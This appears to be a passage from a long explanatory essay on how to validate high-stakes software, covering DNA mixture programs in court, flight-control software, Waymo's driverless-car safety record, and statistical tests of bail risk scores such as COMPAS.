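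Suppose one person in 1,000 has a profile that would explain the peaks as well as the suspect's does, and no other profile would explain them at all. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000, but this does not mean the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect contributed. If 10,000 other people were as likely as the suspect to have touched the gun, about ten of them would fit too. Without other evidence, the chance that the suspect is the contributor would then be about one in eleven.

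To test such a program, a laboratory mixes DNA from volunteers in measured amounts. The testers know who contributed, so they can check that the program gives high ratios to those people and low ones to everyone else. However, they do not know what each ratio should be, because it depends on the program's assumptions about how common each variant is in the population, how much peaks vary between runs and how many people contributed.

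Two reasonable programs can disagree, and there is no correct figure to check them against. In a New York murder case in 2016, STRmix produced a likelihood ratio that pointed to the defendant, Oral Hillary, while TrueAllele's result was inconclusive. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not done its own validation of the program.

Testers can still check whether the ratios are too high overall. If a program's assumptions are right, someone who did not contribute has at most one chance in *k* of getting a ratio of *k* or more. By definition, any set of peaks with a ratio of at least *k* is at least *k* times less probable if the person did not contribute than if they did. Since the probabilities of all such sets add up to at most 1 if the person contributed, they add up to at most 1/*k* if the person did not.

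Among 10,000 people known not to have contributed to a DNA sample, at most about 100 should receive a likelihood ratio of 100 or more. If 500 do, the program overstates the evidence. This check becomes impractical for the very large ratios that prosecutors often present. To support a claim that non-contributors receive a ratio of 49 million or more at most once in 49 million comparisons, testers would need to run about 150 million comparisons with no such result. A computer can generate that many imaginary profiles, but the simulation would rely on assumptions about how common each genetic variant is, and far fewer real laboratory mixtures are available.

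The published tests also covered a limited range of mixtures. In 2016, PCAST considered some programs valid for three-person mixtures in which each person supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA, and wanted substantially more evidence for anything harder. Thirty-one laboratories later pooled their STRmix tests on 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. The ratios distinguished contributors from other people less well when the contributor had left little DNA or the mixture included many people. A good program should produce this pattern, but each laboratory still needs to know whether its sample resembles the ones tested.

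### Test results and source code in court

American judges decide whether a jury may hear such evidence, and in federal courts they follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The court told judges to consider whether a scientific method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use and whether the relevant experts generally accept it. A judge need not treat any one of these as decisive. The known error rate is often a more demanding consideration than testability, because a method can be testable even if nobody has tested it thoroughly.

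In *United States v. Gissantaner*, prosecutors charged Daniel Gissantaner, who had a previous felony conviction, with illegally possessing a pistol. A Michigan police laboratory found DNA from three people on the pistol. The DNA software STRmix calculated that the results were 49 million times more probable if Gissantaner was one of the three than if he was not. The trial judge excluded this evidence as unreliable, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 2021.

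The appeals court reasoned that scientists can test STRmix with laboratory mixtures and have done so repeatedly. It cited a study in which the program excluded about 99% of people who had not contributed, and noted that most of the false inclusions came with low likelihood ratios. This is good evidence that the program works in general, but weaker evidence that it was right about the pistol, because the contributor whom STRmix linked to Gissantaner had supplied only about 7% of the DNA, well below the 20% minimum PCAST set in 2016.

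A month earlier, a New Jersey appeals court had decided *State v. Pickett*, which concerned what a defendant may examine before a judge rules on reliability. Prosecutors in a murder case wanted to use results from TrueAllele. Corey Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, so their expert could look for mistakes. Cybergenetics considered the code a trade secret and offered to let an expert read it only under tight restrictions. It also argued that studies had already validated the program, and that reading some 170,000 lines of code could take eight and a half years.

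The court ordered the company to give the defence its code under a protective order that forbids sharing it. The court wanted an independent check because people connected with Cybergenetics had taken part in much of the testing. It also had the example of an earlier DNA program, whose code a judge made New York City's medical examiner release in 2016. A defence expert discovered that the program dropped some data from its calculations without notifying the user.

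The two rulings are compatible, since a judge could give the defence the code and then admit the evidence because the program tests well. A court can order a company to disclose its code, but that does not make the program less complex, and finding a fault in the code does not show how often the fault changes the answer. Tests can show that, but they may miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples. A defence expert with a working copy of the program could test it on new mixtures and read the relevant code when a result looked wrong.

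### Proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert witnesses, now includes Daubert's requirements. The rule covers DNA software when an analyst presents the results, as usually happens. It does not cover a program's output that a party offers without an expert, for example through an employee who ran the program but does not know how it works. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to hold such output to the same standard of reliability.

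The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A trial lawyers' association warned that the rule could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that poorer litigants could not afford the necessary experts.

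The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted the rule in May. The new version would apply to artificial intelligence instead of all "machine-generated" evidence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. In an accompanying note, the committee advises judges to reject most systems whose workings nobody can explain, but a party could overcome this by having an expert show how the system was trained and that validation studies found a low error rate. Judges would also consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether the other side had access to it. The draft therefore draws on the reasoning in both *Gissantaner* and *Pickett*.

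The committee sought advice from technical experts instead of releasing this version for public comment. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) recounts that panellists at the committee's Boston meeting on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the output of ordinary software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). As of December 2026, Rule 707 remains a proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

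## Flight control software and driverless cars

Very low error rates are even harder to demonstrate for flight control software than for DNA programs. On many airliners, computers move the wing and tail surfaces in response to the pilot's controls, so a software failure could cause a crash. Engineers can usually recognise such a failure, and they can feasibly test the software for long enough to measure an ordinary error rate, but not for long enough to show that it fails as rarely as it has to.

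### A million years of testing

Software faults are there from the start, rather than developing through wear as they can in an engine part. Each one causes a failure only when particular inputs arrive. Since nobody can predict when that will happen, engineers can still describe the software by a failure rate.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure. The two NASA engineers took a requirement that the software have no more than a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One failure in a billion such flights means one in about 10¹⁰ hours of running. More copies would shorten the wait:

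| Copies running at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Systems of this kind are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. A test without failures would take even longer, because by the 3/*n* rule, 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻¹⁰ per hour requires 3 × 10¹⁰ hours, or more than three million years for one copy.

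### Why fixing bugs does not close the gap

Programmers repair each fault as it appears, so the finished program should be better than its test record suggests. Statisticians have built models that use the record of past repairs to predict how reliable the program has become.

Butler and Finelli applied one of these models to six programs from an earlier experiment. In the first program, the chance of failure on a single input fell from 98% after one repair to less than 0.1% after six. Flight control software takes in about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so the chance of failure on each input must be no more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend had continued, the programmers would have reached that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would have taken about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would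 have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a military-style command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and programmers would need another long test to rule that out.

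Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. However, in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too, even if the teams never spoke.

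Testers could measure how often the versions fail together, but this would again take too long. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that testers could run the system for 100 years, see no joint failures and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. They would then believe the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

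### What failure-free running shows

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini derive this from a simple model. Let λ be the failure rate per hour, and assume it is constant. The chance of surviving a test of *t*₀ hours is then e^(−λ*t*₀). If the tester starts with no reason to favour one value of λ over another, the test makes high values less plausible, and the weight on each value becomes *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging over all values gives the chance of surviving a further *t* hours:

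P(no failure in *t* hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ*t*) *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. The chance that the same program will run for another million hours is only about one in 1,000.

Like the 3/*n* rule, this result requires realistic tests and an unchanged program. It also assumes that the testers notice every failure and know nothing about the program beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini admit that the last assumption is unrealistic, so they asked what someone would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude afterwards that the program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one typical case, the person would already have had to give it a 46% chance, so nearly all the confidence comes from something other than the test.

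With faster computers, ten thousand simulated copies running at 1,000 times normal speed would complete 10¹⁰ hours in about six weeks. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepts that very long simulated tests are now feasible, but warns that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is sound and whether it recognises every wrong answer. For example, if engineers left a rare combination of ice and sensor failure out of the simulation, no number of simulated hours would reveal how the software handles it.

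### Why anyone asks for one failure in a billion hours

Regulators have to consider every flight by every aircraft of the same type, which is why they require a failure rate so low that nobody can demonstrate it. A system a hundred times less reliable would still be very safe for one passenger on one flight.

The usual requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, which is ten times the limit Butler and Finelli used. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates about 100 million hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that, at the required rate, a given system has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in that time. An airliner has many critical systems. If it had 20, each just meeting the requirement, the fleet would have about two catastrophic failures on average. If each system were a hundred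 times worse, the fleet would have about 200.

The requirement is therefore sensible, but an aircraft maker can't wait for the fleet's whole working life before selling the first aircraft.

### How aviation certifies software

Aviation authorities approve software mainly on evidence about how its makers designed and checked it. The main standard is DO-178C, which sets more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) counts 71 objectives for the most critical level. Much of the work is examining requirements, specifications and code, though the makers also run tests.

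Software certified under the DO-178 standards has a good record. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in it. This depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor gave a false reading. The software met its specification, but the specification was dangerous, and checking code against a specification cannot find mistakes in the specification itself.

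*Bounding the Black Box* also says the standard sets an acceptable failure probability for each function, and recommends it as a model for regulating AI. An earlier edition of the standard, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, contradicts that description. Its drafters found no way to estimate the probability of remaining software errors that they could trust to the level required, so they set no numerical limits for software. The acceptable failure probabilities come from safety rules for the aircraft's systems, and engineers use them to decide how strict the software process must be.

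Littlewood and Strigini objected that the authorities demand a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove that software achieves it, accept "some other, insufficient method of certification". Following good practice may improve software, but it does not show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that others had used their argument to defend the standard, saying it was right not to ask for an impossible proof.

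### The chance that a program has no faults

There is a reply to the objection, and Strigini helped to develop it. Evidence about design and process says little about how often a faulty program will fail, but it can support a claim that the program has no dangerous faults at all. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, show why such a claim is useful. Let *P* be the probability that the program is free of faults and *θ* the probability that a faulty program fails in any one use. The chance of getting through *T* uses without a failure is

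*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *θ*)^*T*

The second term shrinks towards zero as the program is used more, while the first stays the same. If engineers are 95% sure that a program has no faults, the chance that it will ever fail is at most 5%, however many aircraft carry it and however long they fly.

An estimate of *θ* alone becomes less useful as *T* grows. Bertolino and Strigini calculated the chance that three systems would never fail in service if all the evidence came from testing, with *P* set to zero:

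| System | Uses in service | *θ* = 10⁻³ | *θ* = 10⁻⁷ | *θ* = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emergency shutdown in a nuclear plant** | 60 | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| **Critical system in an airliner type** | 3.6 million | almost 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| **Critical system in a popular car** | 3 billion | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5% |

The nuclear plant's shutdown system acts only about twice a year, so a few thousand successful tests are enough, whereas the driverless car needs far more tests than anyone could run.

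Rushby uses the same reasoning to explain what certification does. More checking makes engineers more confident that the software has no faults. This is a better account of certification than treating it as indirect evidence of a particular failure rate. Rushby suggests that confidence above 99% could be enough to approve an aircraft's software, but someone still has to justify that figure.

Past projects could in principle supply the figure. If a development method has produced *n* fault-free programs in *n* attempts, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next program will be fault-free at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 99% would take 98 comparable projects, all fault-free, and it can take decades of service to learn whether a program had a rare fault. They also found in 2011 that nobody was recording how often properties engineers had "proved"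 turned out to be false. The reply therefore shows what kind of evidence would meet the requirement, but the industry has not gathered enough of it to give a number.

Ordinary testing is still useful even when the process evidence is strong. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because of a guidance fault that was certain to destroy it. Bertolino and Strigini point out that one realistic test would have exposed the fault.

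### Simple backups and machine-learned components

Designers can also avoid depending heavily on complex software. Under British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to have a separate safety system as well.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out how much a very simple backup can reduce the risk of failure. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* illustrates their method with a complex program that fails dangerously on one demand in 1,000. The backup only brings the system to a safe state, and its code is short enough for engineers to be 99.9% sure it has no faults. Even if a faulty backup always failed when the main program did, both would fail on one demand in a million. The engineers must add the chance that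 one mistake, such as a misunderstood requirement, disables both. British nuclear practice sets this at no less than one in 100,000, which brings the total to about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from shared mistakes.

The method suits neural networks because engineers can test the network to a modest level and reserve their strictest checks for the backup. However, it needs a safe state to fall back on, such as shutdown in a reactor, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

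Process evidence for the network itself is harder to obtain, because a reviewer can trace a line of ordinary code back to the requirement it meets but cannot do the same for one of a network's millions of internal numbers. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) cites guidance on machine learning that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued in March 2024. That guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more independent systems for later. EASA opened a consultation on more formal guidance in November 2025. The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap in July 2024 that distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. It gives priority to the first kind, to which earlier test evidence still applies because the network no longer changes.

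### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Driverless cars have to meet a lower standard than airliners, because human drivers crash much more often than airline pilots do. Even so, deaths are rare per mile driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

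In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people over nearly three trillion miles, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their own rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover a distance without a death that follows from the 3/*n* rule:

*n* ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death during the test would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

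This would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. If they were actually 20% safer, the same fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take around 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing it. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported for every 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The fleet could drive that far in two months.

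Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulations, limited trials on public roads and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. Such trials expose the public to a car before anyone knows its death rate. But Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, cites later RAND research suggesting that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

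### Waymo's record

Waymo now has far more than 100 cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) puts its fleet at about 4,000. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

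| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any injury** | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| **Airbag opened in any vehicle** | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| **Serious injury or death** | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

These figures are strong evidence about injuries, because chance could hardly explain a gap of more than 800 crashes. Only three serious crashes were observed, but the long-run average for that distance is unlikely to be above nine, still far below 58. Waymo includes crashes that were another driver's fault, and it publishes the data so that others can check the calculation.

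An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The study was not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

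The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but that calculation required a record without deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on the Arizona news site Tucson.com, describes a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind and fell into the road, where another car struck the rider and drove away. Waymo's software may have done nothing wrong, but this death has to be included in any comparison that counts every death involving human drivers.

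At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. By chance, they would cause one or none about a fifth of the time, so a record with a single death would not show that Waymo's cars had a lower death rate. The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes rural roads and motorways. It counts a death once even if two cars were involved, whereas a company's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars.

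Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths, so it offers indirect evidence. In simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The fall in serious injuries also suggests that the software would reduce deaths, since crashes that seriously injure people often come close to killing someone. But a new kind of driver could have a rare fault that caused few injuries and many deaths, and the fault might not appear in the data until it did harm.

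### Which human drivers to compare with

Crash rates are hard to compare because human drivers and driverless car companies don't report the same kinds of crashes. Human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Driverless car companies must report even minor contact, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. The crash counts in the IIHS study therefore depended on judgement. Researchers read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies and decided that only 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to tell the police. Waymo instead raised the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes.

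These choices most affect the results for individual cities. IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo's newer figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures differ partly because they measure different kinds of crash. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report may also have affected the San Francisco result. The two sources agree closely on injury crashes overall, which makes that finding more convincing than the result for any one city.

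The roads and passengers differ as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. They also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. However, Waymo's own benchmark leaves out freeways. Empty seats probably explain little of the improvement, because an airbag can open in an empty car, and crashes with airbags fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

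Some critics object to using the average driver as the benchmark, because the average includes drunk and distracted people and those in old cars without modern safety equipment. Infobae reports the argument that the results mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo answers that such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up only about a quarter of all crashes. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, against about 404 expected from human drivers, and braking technology alone could hardly explain that difference. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars also led to 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models.

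The objection about drunk and distracted drivers is harder to answer. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rate directly. A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis can reasonably compare them with the average driver, because the taxis will share the road with everyone. A careful driver deciding whether to ride in one instead of driving needs a stricter comparison.

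The benchmark also changes over time. The US traffic death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 figure. If human-driven cars continue to improve, a driverless car that was safer than average when it went on sale may not remain so.

### Software that changes between miles

Waymo's 271 million miles cover many versions of its software, and a small change in code can cause a large change in behaviour. Waymo replies that safety researchers often combine data from different versions of a technology, as in studies of emergency braking in cars from several manufacturers.

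Combining data from different software versions is reasonable for estimating how much good Waymo's cars have done so far, but it is less informative about the version now on the road. Suppose a new version has driven ten million miles. At the rates in Waymo's data, human drivers would have had about 38 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars about seven, so the company could soon tell if an update had made injuries much more common. But ten million miles without a death would be compatible with a death rate 28 times the human rate.

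Waymo relies on a "safety case" to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. This is a structured argument that draws on simulations, tests and a review of the design. Aviation certifies software in a similar way, and how much confidence the process deserves is an open question in both cases. Waymo can at least compare its judgements with what happens later on the road.

New conditions raise the same problem as new software. Waymo now drives on freeways, but its published comparison covers only surface streets because it has too few freeway miles. In May 2026, it suspended freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The Tucson.com article found no federal record of a Waymo crash related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company would have found no reason to stop by counting such crashes there.

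## Risk scores for bail and parole

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, mainly by predicting whether the person would skip court or commit a crime if released. Parole boards make similar predictions about prisoners, and many courts and boards consult a risk score. A court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns what that person would have done outside, whereas a company that runs driverless cars learns about their crashes because the cars are on the road. If courts and boards detain everyone who scores high, nobody can find out how many of those people would have caused no trouble.

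### How outsiders tested COMPAS

One of the most widely used scores is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, formerly Northpointe, is now called equivant. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* says the input is 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10 for each kind of risk. Scores up to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe told ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, that the formula uses education and employment, but it kept the calculations secret.

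Outsiders could still test COMPAS, because they needed only the scores and a record of what people did next. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how journalists obtained both under Florida's open-records law. Broward County gave them the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years. They had enough information on 7,214 people:

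| | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| **No new arrest** | 2,681 | 1,282 |
| **New arrest** | 1,216 | 2,035 |

COMPAS was right about 65% of these people. Its false-alarm rate was 32% and its miss rate 37%. It did much worse on violent crime, where only 20% of the people it predicted would offend did so. The results don't show how well it works for parole, because the journalists left parole scores out of their analysis.

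ProPublica's test broadly agreed with Northpointe's own. ProPublica found that the 1-to-10 score correctly ranked the risk of two defendants about 66% of the time, and the company had reported 68%. Both figures are below the 70% that the company's study described as satisfactory. Such outside checks were unusual. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 risk assessment methods, most of which had been examined in only one or two American studies, often by the people who developed them.

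### Why the two sides disagreed about fairness

ProPublica's best-known finding was that COMPAS's errors differed by race. Among people with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. Northpointe disputed the analysis and argued that a score should mean the same thing whatever a person's race. By that measure, COMPAS did fairly well, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score had a new arrest.

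The two measures conflict because the groups had different arrest rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in this data. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in another will have a new arrest. In each group, a score flags 60% of the people who will have a new arrest, and 60% of the people it flags will have one. In the first group it correctly flags 30 people and wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who will not have a new arrest, a false-alarm rate of 40%. In the second it correctly flags 24 and wrongly flags 16 of 60, a rate of 27%. Such a difference arises whenever groups have different arrest rates and an imperfect score has the same miss rate in each group and the same share of flagged people who have a new arrest. People have to decide which disparity matters more, because testing can only measure them.

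*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in the journalists' dataset. The journalists had required two full years of information only for people without a new arrest, which made the arrest rates too high. The mistake had little effect on the false-alarm and miss rates, and the conflict between the two measures remains.

### Untrained people against the score

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 participants online and gave each one 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants, including details such as age, sex and criminal record. The participants predicted recidivism correctly about 62% of the time. When the researchers pooled the answers for each of 1,000 defendants, accuracy rose to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS,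 according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well.

Equivant, the developer of COMPAS, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score uses only six inputs. Most of the 137 items help staff assess what support a person needs. The company also suspected that the researchers had built and tested their two-factor formula on the same data, and it took the similar accuracy figures as confirmation that COMPAS works. The correction about inputs is important, but it also makes COMPAS look much more like the simple formula.

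*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that the earlier experiment had made the task unusually easy for the human participants. Participants learned after every answer whether they were right, which judges seldom do, and nearly half of the defendants had reoffended. Lin and colleagues got almost the same result under those conditions. They then asked about violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants were rearrested. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it.

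Predicting that nobody would be violent would also achieve the 89%, so how well each method ranks people is more informative. Using data from a southwestern state, Lin and colleagues gave participants fuller descriptions and no feedback. The half of the group that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. For an established score called the LSI-R, the figure was 74%. Scores can therefore improve on unaided human judgement, at least when members of the public do the judging.

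### Outcomes that nobody can observe

These tests relied on people who had the chance to reoffend. Suppose a court hears 1,000 cases and releases 700 defendants, of whom 140, or 20%, reoffend. If the court had released everyone, the rate would have been between 14% (140 in 1,000), if none of the other 300 reoffended, and 44% (440 in 1,000), if all of them did. A larger sample would not narrow this range, because the same share of outcomes would be missing.

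Using a score can make the problem worse. Before a court adopts one, judges release some people who would have scored high, and how those people behave shows how often a high score is wrong. If the court then detains everyone above a threshold, nobody can tell which of them would have been safe to release, and the records show only the errors made about people who scored low.

Missing outcomes also affect anyone who builds a new score from the records. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, examined 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear in court, because they were in custody. A program trained on these records without accounting for custody could learn that the defendants judges worried about most were the safest, much as the pneumonia model did with asthmatics.

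Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways to handle cases where the defendant was detained. A developer can accept the recorded outcomes, assume that every detained defendant would have missed court, or leave these defendants out. The developer can also give extra weight to released defendants who resemble them, or assign them the outcomes of the most similar released defendants. The choice changed the predictions more than switching between three types of model did, and there was no way to tell from the data which choice was right.

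### Learning from lenient judges

Some judges release many more people than others. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used this variation to recover some of the missing information. The researchers had records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released about 74% of them. The researchers trained a program made of many small decision trees to predict who would miss a court date, the only risk judges are supposed to consider under New York law. The program's AUC on new cases was 0.71.

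In New York, the judge who hears a case is largely whoever is working in the courtroom at the time, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released about 83 of every 100 defendants, and the next fifth released about 76. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the 83, whose behaviour after release was on record, and removed the seven that the program rated riskiest. They could then compare the remaining 76 with the 76 whom the stricter judges had released. The outcomes were known for both groups, because the program only detained people whom judges had released.

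The stricter judges' extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. If they had detained the same number of people in the order the program recommended, the reduction would have been 20.1%. They could also have achieved the 9.9% reduction by detaining about three more people in every 100 instead of seven.

This method assumes that cases reach judges more or less at random. Within the same courthouse and period, Kleinberg and colleagues found no systematic link between a judge's leniency and the recorded characteristics of the defendants. The method also assumes that lenient judges aren't unusually good at noticing warning signs that the records omit, such as a defendant's manner in court. If they were, the people they released would be safer than their records suggest, and the method would make the program look better than it is. To check, the researchers trained a model only on people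 released by lenient judges, then used it to predict outcomes for people released by stricter judges. The predictions were about right, which suggests that the lenient judges had no such advantage.

A bolder policy would let the program rank all defendants, including those judges had detained. The researchers had to estimate the outcomes of detained defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. In the version published in 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that this policy could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates.

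Outcomes borrowed from released defendants will be wrong for detained ones if judges had good reasons for detention that do not appear in the records. As a worst case, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that everyone the most lenient judges would detain was certain to miss court. Even then, 58% of the estimated reduction in missed court dates and 44% of the estimated reduction in jailing remained. This is strong evidence that judges could have ranked defendants better. The benefit in practice is less certain, because the estimates assume that judges would always follow the program.

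### Newer methods for missing outcomes

Several recent methods make it clearer how much of a result comes from the data and how much from assumptions. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) sets a limit on how much the hidden cases may differ from observed cases with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose the 1,000 defendants in the example all have the same recorded characteristics. Among the released, the odds of reoffending are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the odds for detained defendants are between half and twice that, then 11% to 33% of them, or between 33 and 100 of the 300, would have reoffended if released. The range for the overall rate narrows from 14–44% to about 17–24%. The narrower range depends entirely on the factor-of-two limit, which someone has to justify with other evidence.

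Recovering some of the hidden outcomes can also help. Mansouri hid known loan repayments, then revealed about 16% of them. Choosing the ones that mattered most typically removed 61% of the uncertainty about large errors, while choosing at random removed only 16%. A hospital may be able to find missing outcomes in another hospital's records, but no records exist of what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

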